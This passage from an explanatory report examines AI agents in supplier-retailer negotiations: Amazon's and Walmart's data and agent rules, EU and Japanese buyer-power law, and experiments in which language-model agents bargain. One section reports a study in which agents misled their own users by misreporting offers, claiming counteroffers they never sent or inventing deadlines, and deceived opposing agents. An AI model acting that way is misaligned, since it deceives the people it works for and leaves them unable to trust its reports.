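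A supplier that accepts a recommendation reveals its trade-offs, as it does when choosing among the options that Pactum's software offers. Seller Assistant then stores the result. Amazon says the stored information includes the supplier's growth goals, which a buyer would ordinarily have to guess.

There is no public evidence that Walmart uses Marty's conversations in price talks or that Amazon sets fees by looking at sellers' limits. Either would be hard for a supplier to detect, so it has to rely on the contract, the law and the company's promises.

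### What Amazon's contract allows

Westmoreland promises that Seller Assistant keeps sellers' data within Amazon's systems and never shares it outside the company. This protects the data from other sellers and outsiders but does not restrict how Amazon uses it, which would matter most to sellers who compete with Amazon.

Amazon's 2025 contract with sellers defines "Your Materials" to include product information, data and anything else the seller provides. Amazon may use these materials free of charge for its marketplace "or other Amazon product or service", and may pass that right on to its affiliates. Amazon keeps the right if the seller leaves. The confidentiality clause covers information about Amazon and its customers, but does not give matching protection to what the seller discloses.

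An uploaded cost sheet seems to fall within that definition, though the license refers to intellectual property and a bare cost figure may not be anybody's property. Amazon may also have internal rules stricter than the contract, but a seller cannot enforce a rule it hasn't been promised, and the contract sends most disputes to private arbitration.

Amazon changed its seller contract in March 2026. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, sellers may no longer use Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. The license that sellers grant to Amazon contains no exception for AI training, and its wording looks broad enough to let Amazon train models on what they provide. Amazon's summary of the March changes lists none to this license.

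Walmart's announcement of Marty does not say what Walmart may do with suppliers' questions. 8th & Walton's *Walmart's AI pivot* predicts that Walmart will set its own data requirements for suppliers to use with its agents. The firm sells training to Walmart suppliers, so it would benefit from new requirements, but its prediction fits the history of message formats and radio tags.

### The European commitments

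The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, opened an investigation in 2019 into Amazon's use of sellers' data. In November 2020 it set out its preliminary view that Amazon's retail business had been feeding independent sellers' private data into automated systems that helped it decide what to offer and at what price. A seller who had spent months finding a product that people wanted could therefore have been helping Amazon compete against them.

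Amazon disagreed, and the case ended in December 2022 with binding commitments from the company, without a fine or a finding that it had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data for its own retail business, whether it was selling other companies' brands or its own. The promise covers data on sales, stock, shipments and shoppers' visits, for single sellers and for many combined, and applies to automated tools as well as employees. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover for a breach without having to prove the original case.

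The data commitments last five years, until about the end of 2027. European sellers will still be protected after that, because the Digital Markets Act, which has bound Amazon's marketplace since March 2024, has no expiry date. The Act forbids designated platforms from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. British regulators accepted a similar commitment from Amazon in November 2023.

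The rules were designed for data that Amazon collected by running the marketplace. The Digital Markets Act also mentions data that business users provide, so it probably covers a cost sheet given to Seller Assistant. Three gaps remain. Amazon might be free to use a seller's price limit to set that seller's fees, because setting fees is not obviously the same as competing with the seller. The European rules do not protect a seller's trade on Amazon's American site. They also do not protect vendors, because vendors sell to Amazon's retail business, which needs their data to place orders.

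A vendor in France whose costs Amazon learned through a portal would therefore have less protection under these rules than a seller there. The vendor might still find help in contract law or in the EU's Data Act, which a later section covers.

### Leaving with the data

Under Amazon's contract, a seller can close its account at any time, while Amazon must usually give 30 days' notice before closing one unless it suspects misconduct. A departing seller may keep records of what it sold, when, in what quantity and at what price. It must delete other reports and insights from Amazon's systems, which count as Amazon's confidential information.

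It is unclear where the assistant's memory of a seller's business would fall, but a seller would struggle to move it. Westmoreland says the memory follows sellers across Amazon's own site, its office assistant Quick and Anthropic's assistant Claude, but Amazon does not say that it follows them to Walmart.

Walmart's portals create a similar problem. According to Nance, Supplier One shows a firm's on-time delivery record for the past 13 weeks, so a firm that wants a longer history must save older records as it goes. Even then, another retailer has no way to check those records.

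Suppliers can transfer skills to other retailers more easily than data. Someone who has learned to forecast demand or write a clear product page can do it for any retailer, but knowing which of three Walmart apps handles a disputed invoice is useless elsewhere. Firms such as 8th & Walton make money by teaching this kind of Walmart-specific knowledge.

Suppose that the mat seller earns $40,000 a year on Amazon and could earn $36,000 on other sites. If moving cost nothing, it would leave once Amazon's fees rose by more than $4,000 a year. Now suppose it would also lose $6,000 while rebuilding its customer reviews, pricing rules and forecasts. Leaving would then pay off within one year only if fees rose by more than $10,000 a year, and within two years only if they rose by more than $7,000 a year. The assistant adds to the cost of moving only by the value of what the seller would have to rebuild,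 which is nothing for a seller that used it twice to check a policy.

Rijo reports that sellers who sign up by the end of December 2026 get a free year of Quick's paid plan, worth up to $720, which may lead more of them to use the tools heavily. Amazon promotes Quick for running a business on and off Amazon, so a seller might also load it with figures from its own website or from Walmart. Quick is a separate product and may have stricter terms, but a seller who wants to keep its other sales private from Amazon would have to read them.

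Claude could have the opposite effect, because a seller that keeps its routines in a general-purpose assistant can use them on several marketplaces and would lose less by leaving one. This is true only as long as each marketplace gives the assistant access.

### Whose agent may enter

A supplier could avoid much of this by using its own agent. In February 2026 Amazon announced rules for such agents, which took effect on March 4 after 15 days' notice, the shortest the contract normally allows. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires any AI agent that enters Amazon's systems to identify itself as automated, follow a new Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks. Sellers accept the rules by continuing to sell on Amazon.

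Amazon allows agents on certain conditions, so EcomCrew's headline overstated the policy by calling it a ban. The conditions have a sensible purpose, since a faulty agent could change thousands of prices or overload the site, and Amazon can't trace a problem to a program that pretends to be a person. But an agent apparently must stop when Amazon asks, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Sellers who replied to the notice wanted to know what it covered. One asked whether it applied to software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers. Another worried that it was now risky to use an outside service that claims refunds from Amazon for goods lost or damaged in Amazon's warehouses. Others were angry, including one who said that sellers couldn't automatically check their own listings for Amazon's mistakes while Amazon collected prices from their websites. A handful of forum replies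 can't show what sellers in general think, but the concern about refunds is a good one, because Amazon can decide whether to allow software that is used to claim money from it.

PPC Land (2026) describes the rules as part of a wider campaign. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon began letting sellers run their Amazon business from an outside assistant, starting with Claude. The feature is a test version for American sellers. Claude already had ties to Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and uses Claude models to power Seller Assistant.

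The Claude plugin gives sellers more choice than they had before. But it also brings Seller Assistant's intelligence and memory into Claude, so sellers who use it may still be getting Amazon's advice through a different interface. An independent agent would be more useful for questions on which sellers' interests differ from Amazon's, such as whether to advertise less or move some stock to another site.

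Walmart has also written rules for outside AI agents, but for those that shop for customers. *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced profiles, a gateway and terms of use for these agents. Suppliers can already connect their own software to Walmart through set interfaces for products, orders and stock. These carry data in fields that Walmart has defined, as EDI did. A supplier's agent could use them to update a catalog, but not to ask Walmart's buyer for a better price.

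## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

Even if a buyer admits a supplier's own agent, the supplier has to worry about how well it bargains. Deployed systems offer little evidence, because the buyers and their vendors hold the records. Researchers have instead run many thousands of bargaining games between AI agents, setting each side's costs and limits so that they can tell who did well. The better model usually got the better deal, and sellers lost more than buyers did from using a weak model. The results are less consistent for the side with the stronger position or the better information.

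### A rational benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes the experiment closest to a trade between firms. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and sells it to a shop, which charges customers $60. They negotiate how many units the shop buys and the total price. The shop knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The trade can create at most about $2,160 in value when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

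The study compares the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could improve its strategy given what it believes about the other, and both revise their beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. A shop that expects high demand wants to appear to expect low demand, because the manufacturer would then settle for less. A shop that expects low demand can prove it by ordering so few units that a high-demand shop would lose too much by copying it. If the shop moves first, its order reveals its demand and the two agree at once. If the manufacturer moves first, a high-demand shop accepts the offer, and a low-demand shop makes a counteroffer that the manufacturer accepts. Rational bargainers would need 1.25 rounds on average.

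The researchers tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model bargained 240 times with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Models | Share of possible gains achieved | Rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
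| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Rational benchmark | | 100% | 1.25 | None |

Better models wasted less but took longer, apparently because they turned down mediocre early offers. Manufacturers that moved first proposed about 60 units on average, midway between the two sensible orders and wrong in either case, so the agents used the next rounds to correct it. The researchers had told the agents that each round of delay would reduce their payoff, and by that measure the delays wiped out about a third of the possible gains. In practice a round between two programs takes seconds, so the delay would matter only where a person has to approve each offer.

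The losing deals are more serious. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a losing deal in 36 percent of its negotiations, despite instructions to refuse such deals. About four-fifths of the errors were on the shop's side. The shop has to estimate how many units it will sell, while the manufacturer only has to multiply its unit cost by the order. An automatic profit check would catch such deals, and Pactum's clients already set limits that their agent cannot cross, but a small supplier that pastes a buyer's offers into a cheap chatbot has no such check.

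### Whether the better model gets more

Model tier accounted for only 8 percent of the differences the experiment could explain in how the agents divided the gains. But that figure comes from models bargaining with copies of themselves, so neither side had the better model. The more useful test paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains.

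| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The better model got more in either role. Upgrading the seller's model moved the split by 7 to 14 points, and upgrading the buyer's moved it by 3 to 10. GPT-5.2 earned $931 a contract selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer.

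However, rank is a poor guide when comparing models from different makers. When the three flagships met, Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent of the gains as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, it wasted almost none of the gains, but the seller gave 91 percent of them to the buyer. In the records, Qwen3-Max answered offers with modest markups over cost, while Gemini opened by claiming more than 80 percent of the gains. The researchers could not say whether this came from the training data, the later tuning or something else. A supplier choosing an agent would learn more from testing it as a seller than from any general ranking.

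When two models bargain, it is also hard to tell whether a high price reflects a skilled seller or a weak buyer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by testing 13 models against the same simulated opponent. Formulas decide the opponent's prices and when it accepts, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Each model played 1,800 games, and its score was the share it captured of the gap between the two sides' limits. If a seller would accept $90 and the buyer would pay $110, a sale at $104 gives the seller a score of 0.7.

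When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached agreement more than 90 percent of the time, but those models' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.19, less than the 0.39 scored by a fixed rule that gave up 30 percent of its remaining room with each offer. A supplier could run that rule in a spreadsheet. Newer or better-known models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.69, ahead of its successor Opus 4.7, and Google's freely downloadable Gemma 4 beat GPT-5.5.

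### Why a weak seller loses more

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a much larger difference between the two roles. They had nine models haggle over 50 real products drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, the buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers had estimated that cost with another model. They measured the discount from the retail price.

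Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the weak GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

The starting price probably explains much of why a weak agent hurts a seller more than a buyer. When two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained, the discount was only about 6 percent. A weak buyer that asks for no discount pays the retail price, so it loses only about 6 percent compared with a strong one. Some buyers paid more than retail, usually after telling the seller their budget. A weak seller can give away its whole margin and then sell below cost. Most contracts between a supplier and a large buyer also start from a known price, such as last year's, and the buyer asks for a reduction, so the supplier is likely to face the same risk as the seller in these experiments.

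### What the gap is worth on $1 million

Suppose a supplier sells parts that cost it $900,000 to make, and two equally strong agents would settle on a price of $1 million. Zhu and colleagues measured the changes below relative to a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents, on the 39 products for which every pairing reached a deal.

| Supplier's agent | Buyer's agent | Change in price | Price | Supplier's profit |
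|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | None | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | +2% | $1,021,000 | $121,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | −7% | $931,000 | $31,000 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | −14% | $859,000 | −$41,000 |

A supplier whose agent is better than the buyer's earns a fifth more profit, while one with a worse agent loses more than two-thirds of its profit or makes a loss. In the worst case, buyers paid 14 percent less. The supplier's costs stay the same, so its profit falls by far more than that. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* mistakenly describes the worst case as a loss of up to 14 percent of profit, and warns that suppliers of large companies could lose millions this way.

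These models are old, and expensive real estate probably dominates the average payments. A newer pair gives a smaller figure. If the parts are worth $1.1 million to the buyer, there is $200,000 to divide. Going by the shares in the supply-chain game, a supplier facing a buyer that uses GPT-5.2 would keep 62 percent of that with GPT-5.2 and 48 percent with GPT-5-mini. The difference is about $29,000, which on a $1 million sale is 3 percent of the price but nearly a third of the profit.

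The supplier would earn that $29,000 once a year. A buyer with a thousand such contracts would gain $29 million from an equivalent advantage, so it can justify spending far more on models, testing and staff.

### Real goods, and people who did not notice

The agents in these experiments bargained over goods that nobody would deliver, but those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real ones. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each got a $100 budget and told Claude, in a short interview, what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Their agents then traded in the company's chat system without consulting them. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

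The company also ran three copies of the market for research. In two of the four versions every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5. This random assignment is a strength because it keeps the better agents from going to the more experienced hagglers. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

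Both gaps are about an eighth of the average price, so the seller's model did not matter much more than the buyer's here. That fits the explanation about starting points, because a used bike has no retail price to limit a buyer's loss. But the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the gaps may partly reflect better opportunities rather than better haggling.

Hardly anyone noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. These people had seen all four outcomes side by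 side, but a supplier whose agent gets $931,000 sees only a signed contract above its costs, not what a better agent would have got.

Asking for a tougher agent did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the advantage almost disappeared once Anthropic controlled for those prices. Anthropic notes that this partly conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents did. The 69 volunteers were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and one of them had asked the agent to be nice.

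A user who stays involved may help an agent more than tough instructions do. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, with and without a user, played by another AI model, whom the agent could consult and who had to approve the deal. Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7 percent on average. A user who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" added nothing, and one who gave guidance only at the start produced about half the gain. The agents working alone already had all of the user's figures, so the gain probably came from the guidance itself. Agents with a user also tended to open with bolder offers.

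The user had to rely on the agent's account of the talks, and in 14.3 percent of games the agent misled its own user. It might report a $48 offer as $52, claim to have sent a counteroffer it hadn't, or invent a deadline. Agents with a user also misled the other side about twice as often. This conduct was unrelated to the payout, so an owner can't treat a good price as a sign of an honest report. An owner could check the report against the actual exchange of offers if the buyer's system lets the supplier keep a copy.

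### Strength in numbers and strength in words

In the supply-chain game, the side that lost less by waiting had the stronger position. The researchers set how much of the deal's value each agent lost with every extra round and told both agents both figures. When the shop lost 10 percent per round and the manufacturer lost 60 percent, the shop took 71 percent of the gains. With the figures swapped, it took 40 percent. Rational bargainers would have given the shop 91 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. The agents' splits were closer to even, which helps the weaker side.

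A firm in a hurry can also tell its agent to act as if it could wait. When sellers really lost 30 percent per round, seven of the nine models earned the most if told that they lost only 10 percent. A supplier that is short of cash could give its agent a false figure like this for free. But the experiment presented the false figure to the other agent as a fact. A buyer that has seen the same supplier ask for early payment three years in a row would have reason to doubt it.

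Words had much less effect than numbers. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models bargained with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would not accept less than $225,000, and the buyer could not pay more than $235,000. In some versions, the instructions described one side as strong or weak. A strong seller had plenty of interest from buyers and no hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell in a recession, "come what may". The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had details of the house and its neighborhood.

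| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If bargaining strength affected prices, the first column would be higher than the second and the third lower than the fourth. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers moved clearly in the expected direction, and o4-mini got $8,700 more for the desperate seller than for the confident one. People who had bargained over the same house, with no such advantage on either side, settled at around $230,000.

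Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use leverage. That is partly right, but they changed only the description and left the price limits the same. Under the bargaining formula, a seller with no other prospects should accept less, but the weak seller's instructions still forbade anything below $225,000. The strong and weak buyers both had a target of $225,000, which may be why so many opened there. An agent that followed its numbers and ignored the description was arguably doing what it was told. A supplier with a good alternative customer should therefore tell its agent the price that customer would pay, not just that business is good.

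### Buying and selling

Neither buyer agents nor supplier agents reliably do better. In the supply-chain game, buyers took slightly more than half of the gains on average when models bargained with copies of themselves, but their share varied widely by the model's maker. Buyers got 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites Hasija and Castillo (2025), who found that agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of their opening offers. Zhang and colleagues had each model buy in half of its games and sell in the other half, so that roles would not skew the comparison between models. A supplier can't tell from its role alone whether bargaining between agents will favor it.

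### Knowing more and getting less

In all five models they tested, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite of economic theory's prediction that the better-informed side will usually take most of the gains. Two copies of a model bargained over cheap groceries, such as a bag of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some trials both sides knew each other's price limits. In others only one side did, and the other knew just the range in which its counterpart's limit lay. Each model played 80 games in each condition.

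| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller is informed | Seller's share when only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The table gives the uninformed side's share, which is above half in every case. Suppose a seller would accept $1.80 for the rice and the buyer would pay up to $2.40. The seller knows only that the buyer's limit is between $2.10 and $3.00, so it asks for $2.80. The buyer knows that a deal is possible and that it gains from any price below $2.40. It raises its offer, the seller comes down, and they meet at $2.25. The uninformed seller gets 45 of the 60 cents between their limits.

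Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of the trials, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew everything. Informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them more eager to reach one. They also misled the other side about their own limits, but gained little from it. The uninformed agents' advantage was similar to that of Schelling's buyer, who could not pay more than $16,000, but their stubbornness came from ignorance. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the prices, the uninformed side kept its advantage, though it was about half as large for GPT-5.2 buyers.

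This isn't reassuring for suppliers. Zhang and colleagues also gave some models extra information about the simulated opponent. Running estimates of the opponent's limit, urgency and manner closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, while the true facts closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the true facts because it could not act on them. The two experiments probably had different results because the opponents differed. The simulator concedes by a fixed formula, so an agent that knows its limit can wait for it to get there, while a stubborn copy of the agent keeps asking for too much.

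Buyers' software can also bargain hard. In the freight agent that Nguyen and colleagues designed, a formula sets every price, so information that a deal is possible does not make the agent's offers more generous. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), purpose-built statistical agents gained more than people did, and more than GPT-4o agents, which tended to make conciliatory offers. Training can also change how a language model bargains. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit, it pushed prices strongly in its favor and became less honest. One version trained as a seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading with it. A vendor that runs thousands of negotiations a year is in a much better position to do this kind of training than a supplier that runs one.

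### What the experiments leave out

None of these games tests the problem that matters most to a dependent supplier, which is that the buyer has better alternatives if the talks fail. In the supply-chain game and in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, both sides get nothing without a deal, so neither has another customer or source of supply. The house sale described such alternatives only in words. The shelving firm has an outside option of 10 against the chain's 40, and the experiments don't show how agents would behave if the payoffs included that difference.

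The agents also had no history with each other in any negotiation. A supplier that concedes 3 percent this year will probably face a buyer next year that starts from the new price and remembers how quickly the supplier gave way. Repeated dealings could also help suppliers, because a buyer that presses too hard may get worse service, and an agent built for a single deal need not account for that risk.

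In most of the games, both sides had the same chance to write and make counteroffers, but a large buyer designs the system that its supplier must use, and the design affects the result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* repeated its main experiment with numbers only, and the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5-mini, while for two of Google's models the gains moved toward the seller. A buyer could test several formats on simulated suppliers and adopt the most profitable one for itself, and the supplier would see only that one.

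Many suppliers will have no agent. Most of the vendors in Walmart's pilot were people answering a chatbot, and experiments in which two agents bargain with each other are a poor guide to those negotiations. People are not necessarily worse off without an agent. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, they did as well as GPT-4o agents, though the people tended to look for fair trades and the agents tended to make concessions. But GPT-4o is an old model, and people in an experiment have set aside time to bargain, unlike an owner answering from a phone between deliveries.

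Finally, the experiments omit confidential data from past deals. When agents had inside information, the researchers gave them the other side's limit directly, whereas a buyer's vendor would have to infer it from records of how the supplier had bargained before. Researchers could test how much such records help by giving one agent the transcripts of a firm's last five negotiations and comparing its results with those of an agent without them. Vendors such as Pactum already have the transcripts to run this test, along with the suppliers' real answers to check the results against.

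## Laws on what a large buyer may impose

A buyer that gets a lower price because it has better software has usually broken no law. Laws on buyer power mostly concern conduct such as paying late, adding charges, punishing suppliers that complain, or setting a price without discussing it. Several governments have tightened these laws since 2025, but legislators wrote them with human buyers in mind.

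Suppose a supermarket chain with yearly sales of €5 billion tells a jam maker with yearly sales of €4 million that, from next year, it will discuss prices only through its AI agent. The jam maker must pay €2,000 a year for the connection, and the chain may reuse any data that passes through it. The jam maker sells 60 percent of its jam to the chain.

No regulator appears to have ruled on such a letter. The table applies each law's wording, and rulings on older practices, to the three demands. It assumes that each law protects this maker, which isn't always true.

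| Law | Talks only with the agent | Connection fee | Data reuse | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU food directive | Allowed | Probably banned if it is a flat charge | Banned only for trade secrets taken unlawfully | National fines |
| EU Data Act, Article 13 | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed unfair if it does serious harm | The clause does not bind |
| Japan's subcontracting law | Banned if the agent cannot really discuss the price | Probably banned | Possibly banned | Public recommendation, repayment |
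| Germany's dependence rule | Probably allowed | Banned without a good reason | Possibly banned | Fines of up to 10% of turnover |
| UK groceries code | Allowed with notice | Mostly banned | Not specifically covered | Fines of up to 1% of UK turnover |
| US federal law | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly left to the contract | None |

An economist would judge a chain's power over a maker by how much the maker would lose if the chain stopped buying. German law and Japan's general competition law use a similar test, but applying it takes a long investigation. The other laws use signs of power that are easier to check, such as turnover, staff numbers or a list of named retailers.

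### The EU's food directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/633* (2019) protects suppliers with a yearly turnover of up to €2 million from buyers with more than €2 million. The same rule applies at €10 million, €50 million, €150 million and €350 million. The jam maker's turnover is between €2 million and €10 million, so the directive protects it from any buyer above €10 million.

Turnover is a rough measure of dependence. The directive doesn't protect a food maker with €11 million in turnover that sells 80 percent of its output to a buyer with €45 million, because it protects firms of that size only against buyers above €50 million. It also doesn't cover the shelving firm described in the first section, which doesn't make food.

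The directive forbids nine practices outright and six more unless the parties clearly agreed to them beforehand. Neither list covers a buyer's choice to negotiate through software. The chain may not unilaterally change prices, payment terms or delivery arrangements in an agreement already in force, whether a person or an agent announces the change. The maker can also demand written confirmation of the terms, which would help if they later disagreed about what the agent had accepted.

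The €2,000 fee is more vulnerable. A buyer may not require payments that are unrelated to the sale of the supplier's products. The directive's preamble treats payments as unfair if they don't relate to "a specific sales transaction", and the maker would owe the €2,000 even in a year when the chain bought no jam. The chain would argue that its agent exists to negotiate sales, but it might do better to call the fee a charge for listing the jam. Such a charge is lawful if the maker clearly agreed to it, though the maker could then ask for a written estimate of the cost and the basis for it. The directive deals with payments, so it probably doesn't cover the money the maker spends on its own software and staff.

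It does little to protect the data. Buyers may not unlawfully acquire, use or disclose a supplier's trade secrets, but a supplier that has signed a clause allowing reuse will struggle to argue that the reuse is unlawful.

An Austrian case has tested the ban on unrelated payments. A food retailer asked suppliers for lump sums that had nothing to do with the goods it was buying, according to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Unfair trading practices*. Binder Grösswang's *Effective, proportionate, dissuasive?* adds that the money was for restructuring and that the retailer presented the payments as voluntary. In November 2023 the authority asked the Cartel Court to fine the retailer for 16 breaches, which could have brought fines of up to €8 million. The court concluded that demands sent at the same time for one purpose count as a single breach, for which Austrian law caps the fine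 at €500,000.

The Cartel Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such a low limit complied with the directive. In January 2026 the Court of Justice answered that countries may treat many demands as one breach, as long as their courts still have enough discretion to set an effective fine. A cap may fail that test if the buyer stood to gain far more than the fine. If the supermarket chain charged 1,000 suppliers €2,000 each, it would collect €2 million in the first year, four times the Austrian cap. The authority planned to ask for its two suspended cases to resume.

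Suppliers also have to be willing to complain. Squire Patton Boggs' *Unfair Trading Practices in the Agri-food Supply Chain* reports that the European Commission planned to propose a revision of the directive in the last quarter of 2026 to strengthen enforcement and reduce suppliers' "fear factor". The directive already lets suppliers ask for confidentiality, complain through a trade association and report a buyer to the authority in either firm's country. But an authority that asks a chain about one unusual demand may reveal who complained.

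Evidence on whether the directive works is mixed. The European Commission's *Commission carried out evaluation of the Directive on unfair trading practices* (2025) concluded that it was already making the food chain fairer. But FoodDrinkEurope's *European Commission report confirms unfair trading practices still hurting Europe’s agri-food chain* (2025) cited a survey in which 62 percent of food and drink companies reported more unfair practices over five years. FoodDrinkEurope represents those manufacturers and is campaigning for stricter rules. Firms that know their rights may also notice more breaches. Since March 2026 a separate regulation has helped national authorities share information and work together on cross-border cases.

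### Data terms under the EU Data Act

Article 13 of the Data Act applies to businesses of any size in any industry, so it could help the shelving firm as well as the jam maker. Under the text set out in Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*, an unfair clause on data does not bind a business if the other side imposed it unilaterally. The Act presumes a clause unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests, especially if the data are commercially sensitive.

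A clause letting the chain use the maker's cost figures to negotiate a lower price next year might well qualify. The chain could try to rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it used only combined figures from many suppliers.

However, Article 13 protects the maker only if it first tried to change the clause, no matter how weak its position. *Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, treats a request to change the clause as an attempt to negotiate. The chain must then prove that it did not impose the clause unilaterally.

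An AI agent could make it easier for the maker to show that it tried to negotiate. If the maker types that it does not accept reuse of its cost data, and the agent replies that it can discuss only prices, the maker has a dated record. A chain could respond by letting the agent offer two versions of the clause, both favorable to the chain. It is unclear whether choosing between them counts as influencing the contract.

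Under Article 13, a clause is also presumptively unfair if it stops the weaker party from getting a copy of the data it provided or generated, during the contract or for a reasonable time afterward. The maker could use this to get copies of its own offers and catalog, though perhaps not of the agent's side of the talks. For an Amazon vendor in France, whom the European rules on sellers' data do not protect, Article 13 may be the best available defense against a broad data clause.

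The rule applies only to data terms, so it does not cover the price of jam, the connection fee or the decision to use an agent. The penalty is also mild, because the chain loses the clause but the rest of the contract stands. A chain that imposes the same clause on 1,000 suppliers loses it only with those that objected and are prepared to fight over it. But the chain loses the whole clause, which gives it some reason to write a moderate one.

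Article 13 has applied to new contracts since 12 September 2025, and from September 2027 it will also cover older ones that have no end date or run until at least January 2034. It is too new to have much of an enforcement record. EU legislators are rewriting parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the proposal includes model contract terms for sharing data and would repeal a 2019 regulation that gives sellers on online platforms some rights to notice and explanations. Governments were still revising the text in May 2026.

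### Japan's duty to discuss prices

Japan comes closest to giving suppliers a right to negotiate. It renamed and revised its 1956 subcontracting law with effect from 1 January 2026. The main addition, outlined in Japanese Law Translation's *The Act to amend the Subcontract Act*, bars buyers from setting a price unilaterally while refusing to discuss it or failing to give the necessary explanations.

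The law covers certain kinds of commissioned work, including manufacturing, repairs and, since the revision, the transport of goods to customers. The buyer must also be above a size threshold and the supplier below it, measured by capital or, under a new test, by number of employees (300, or 100 for many services). The jam maker would qualify if it made jam to the chain's order, such as a store brand, but not if the chain bought the maker's own brand.

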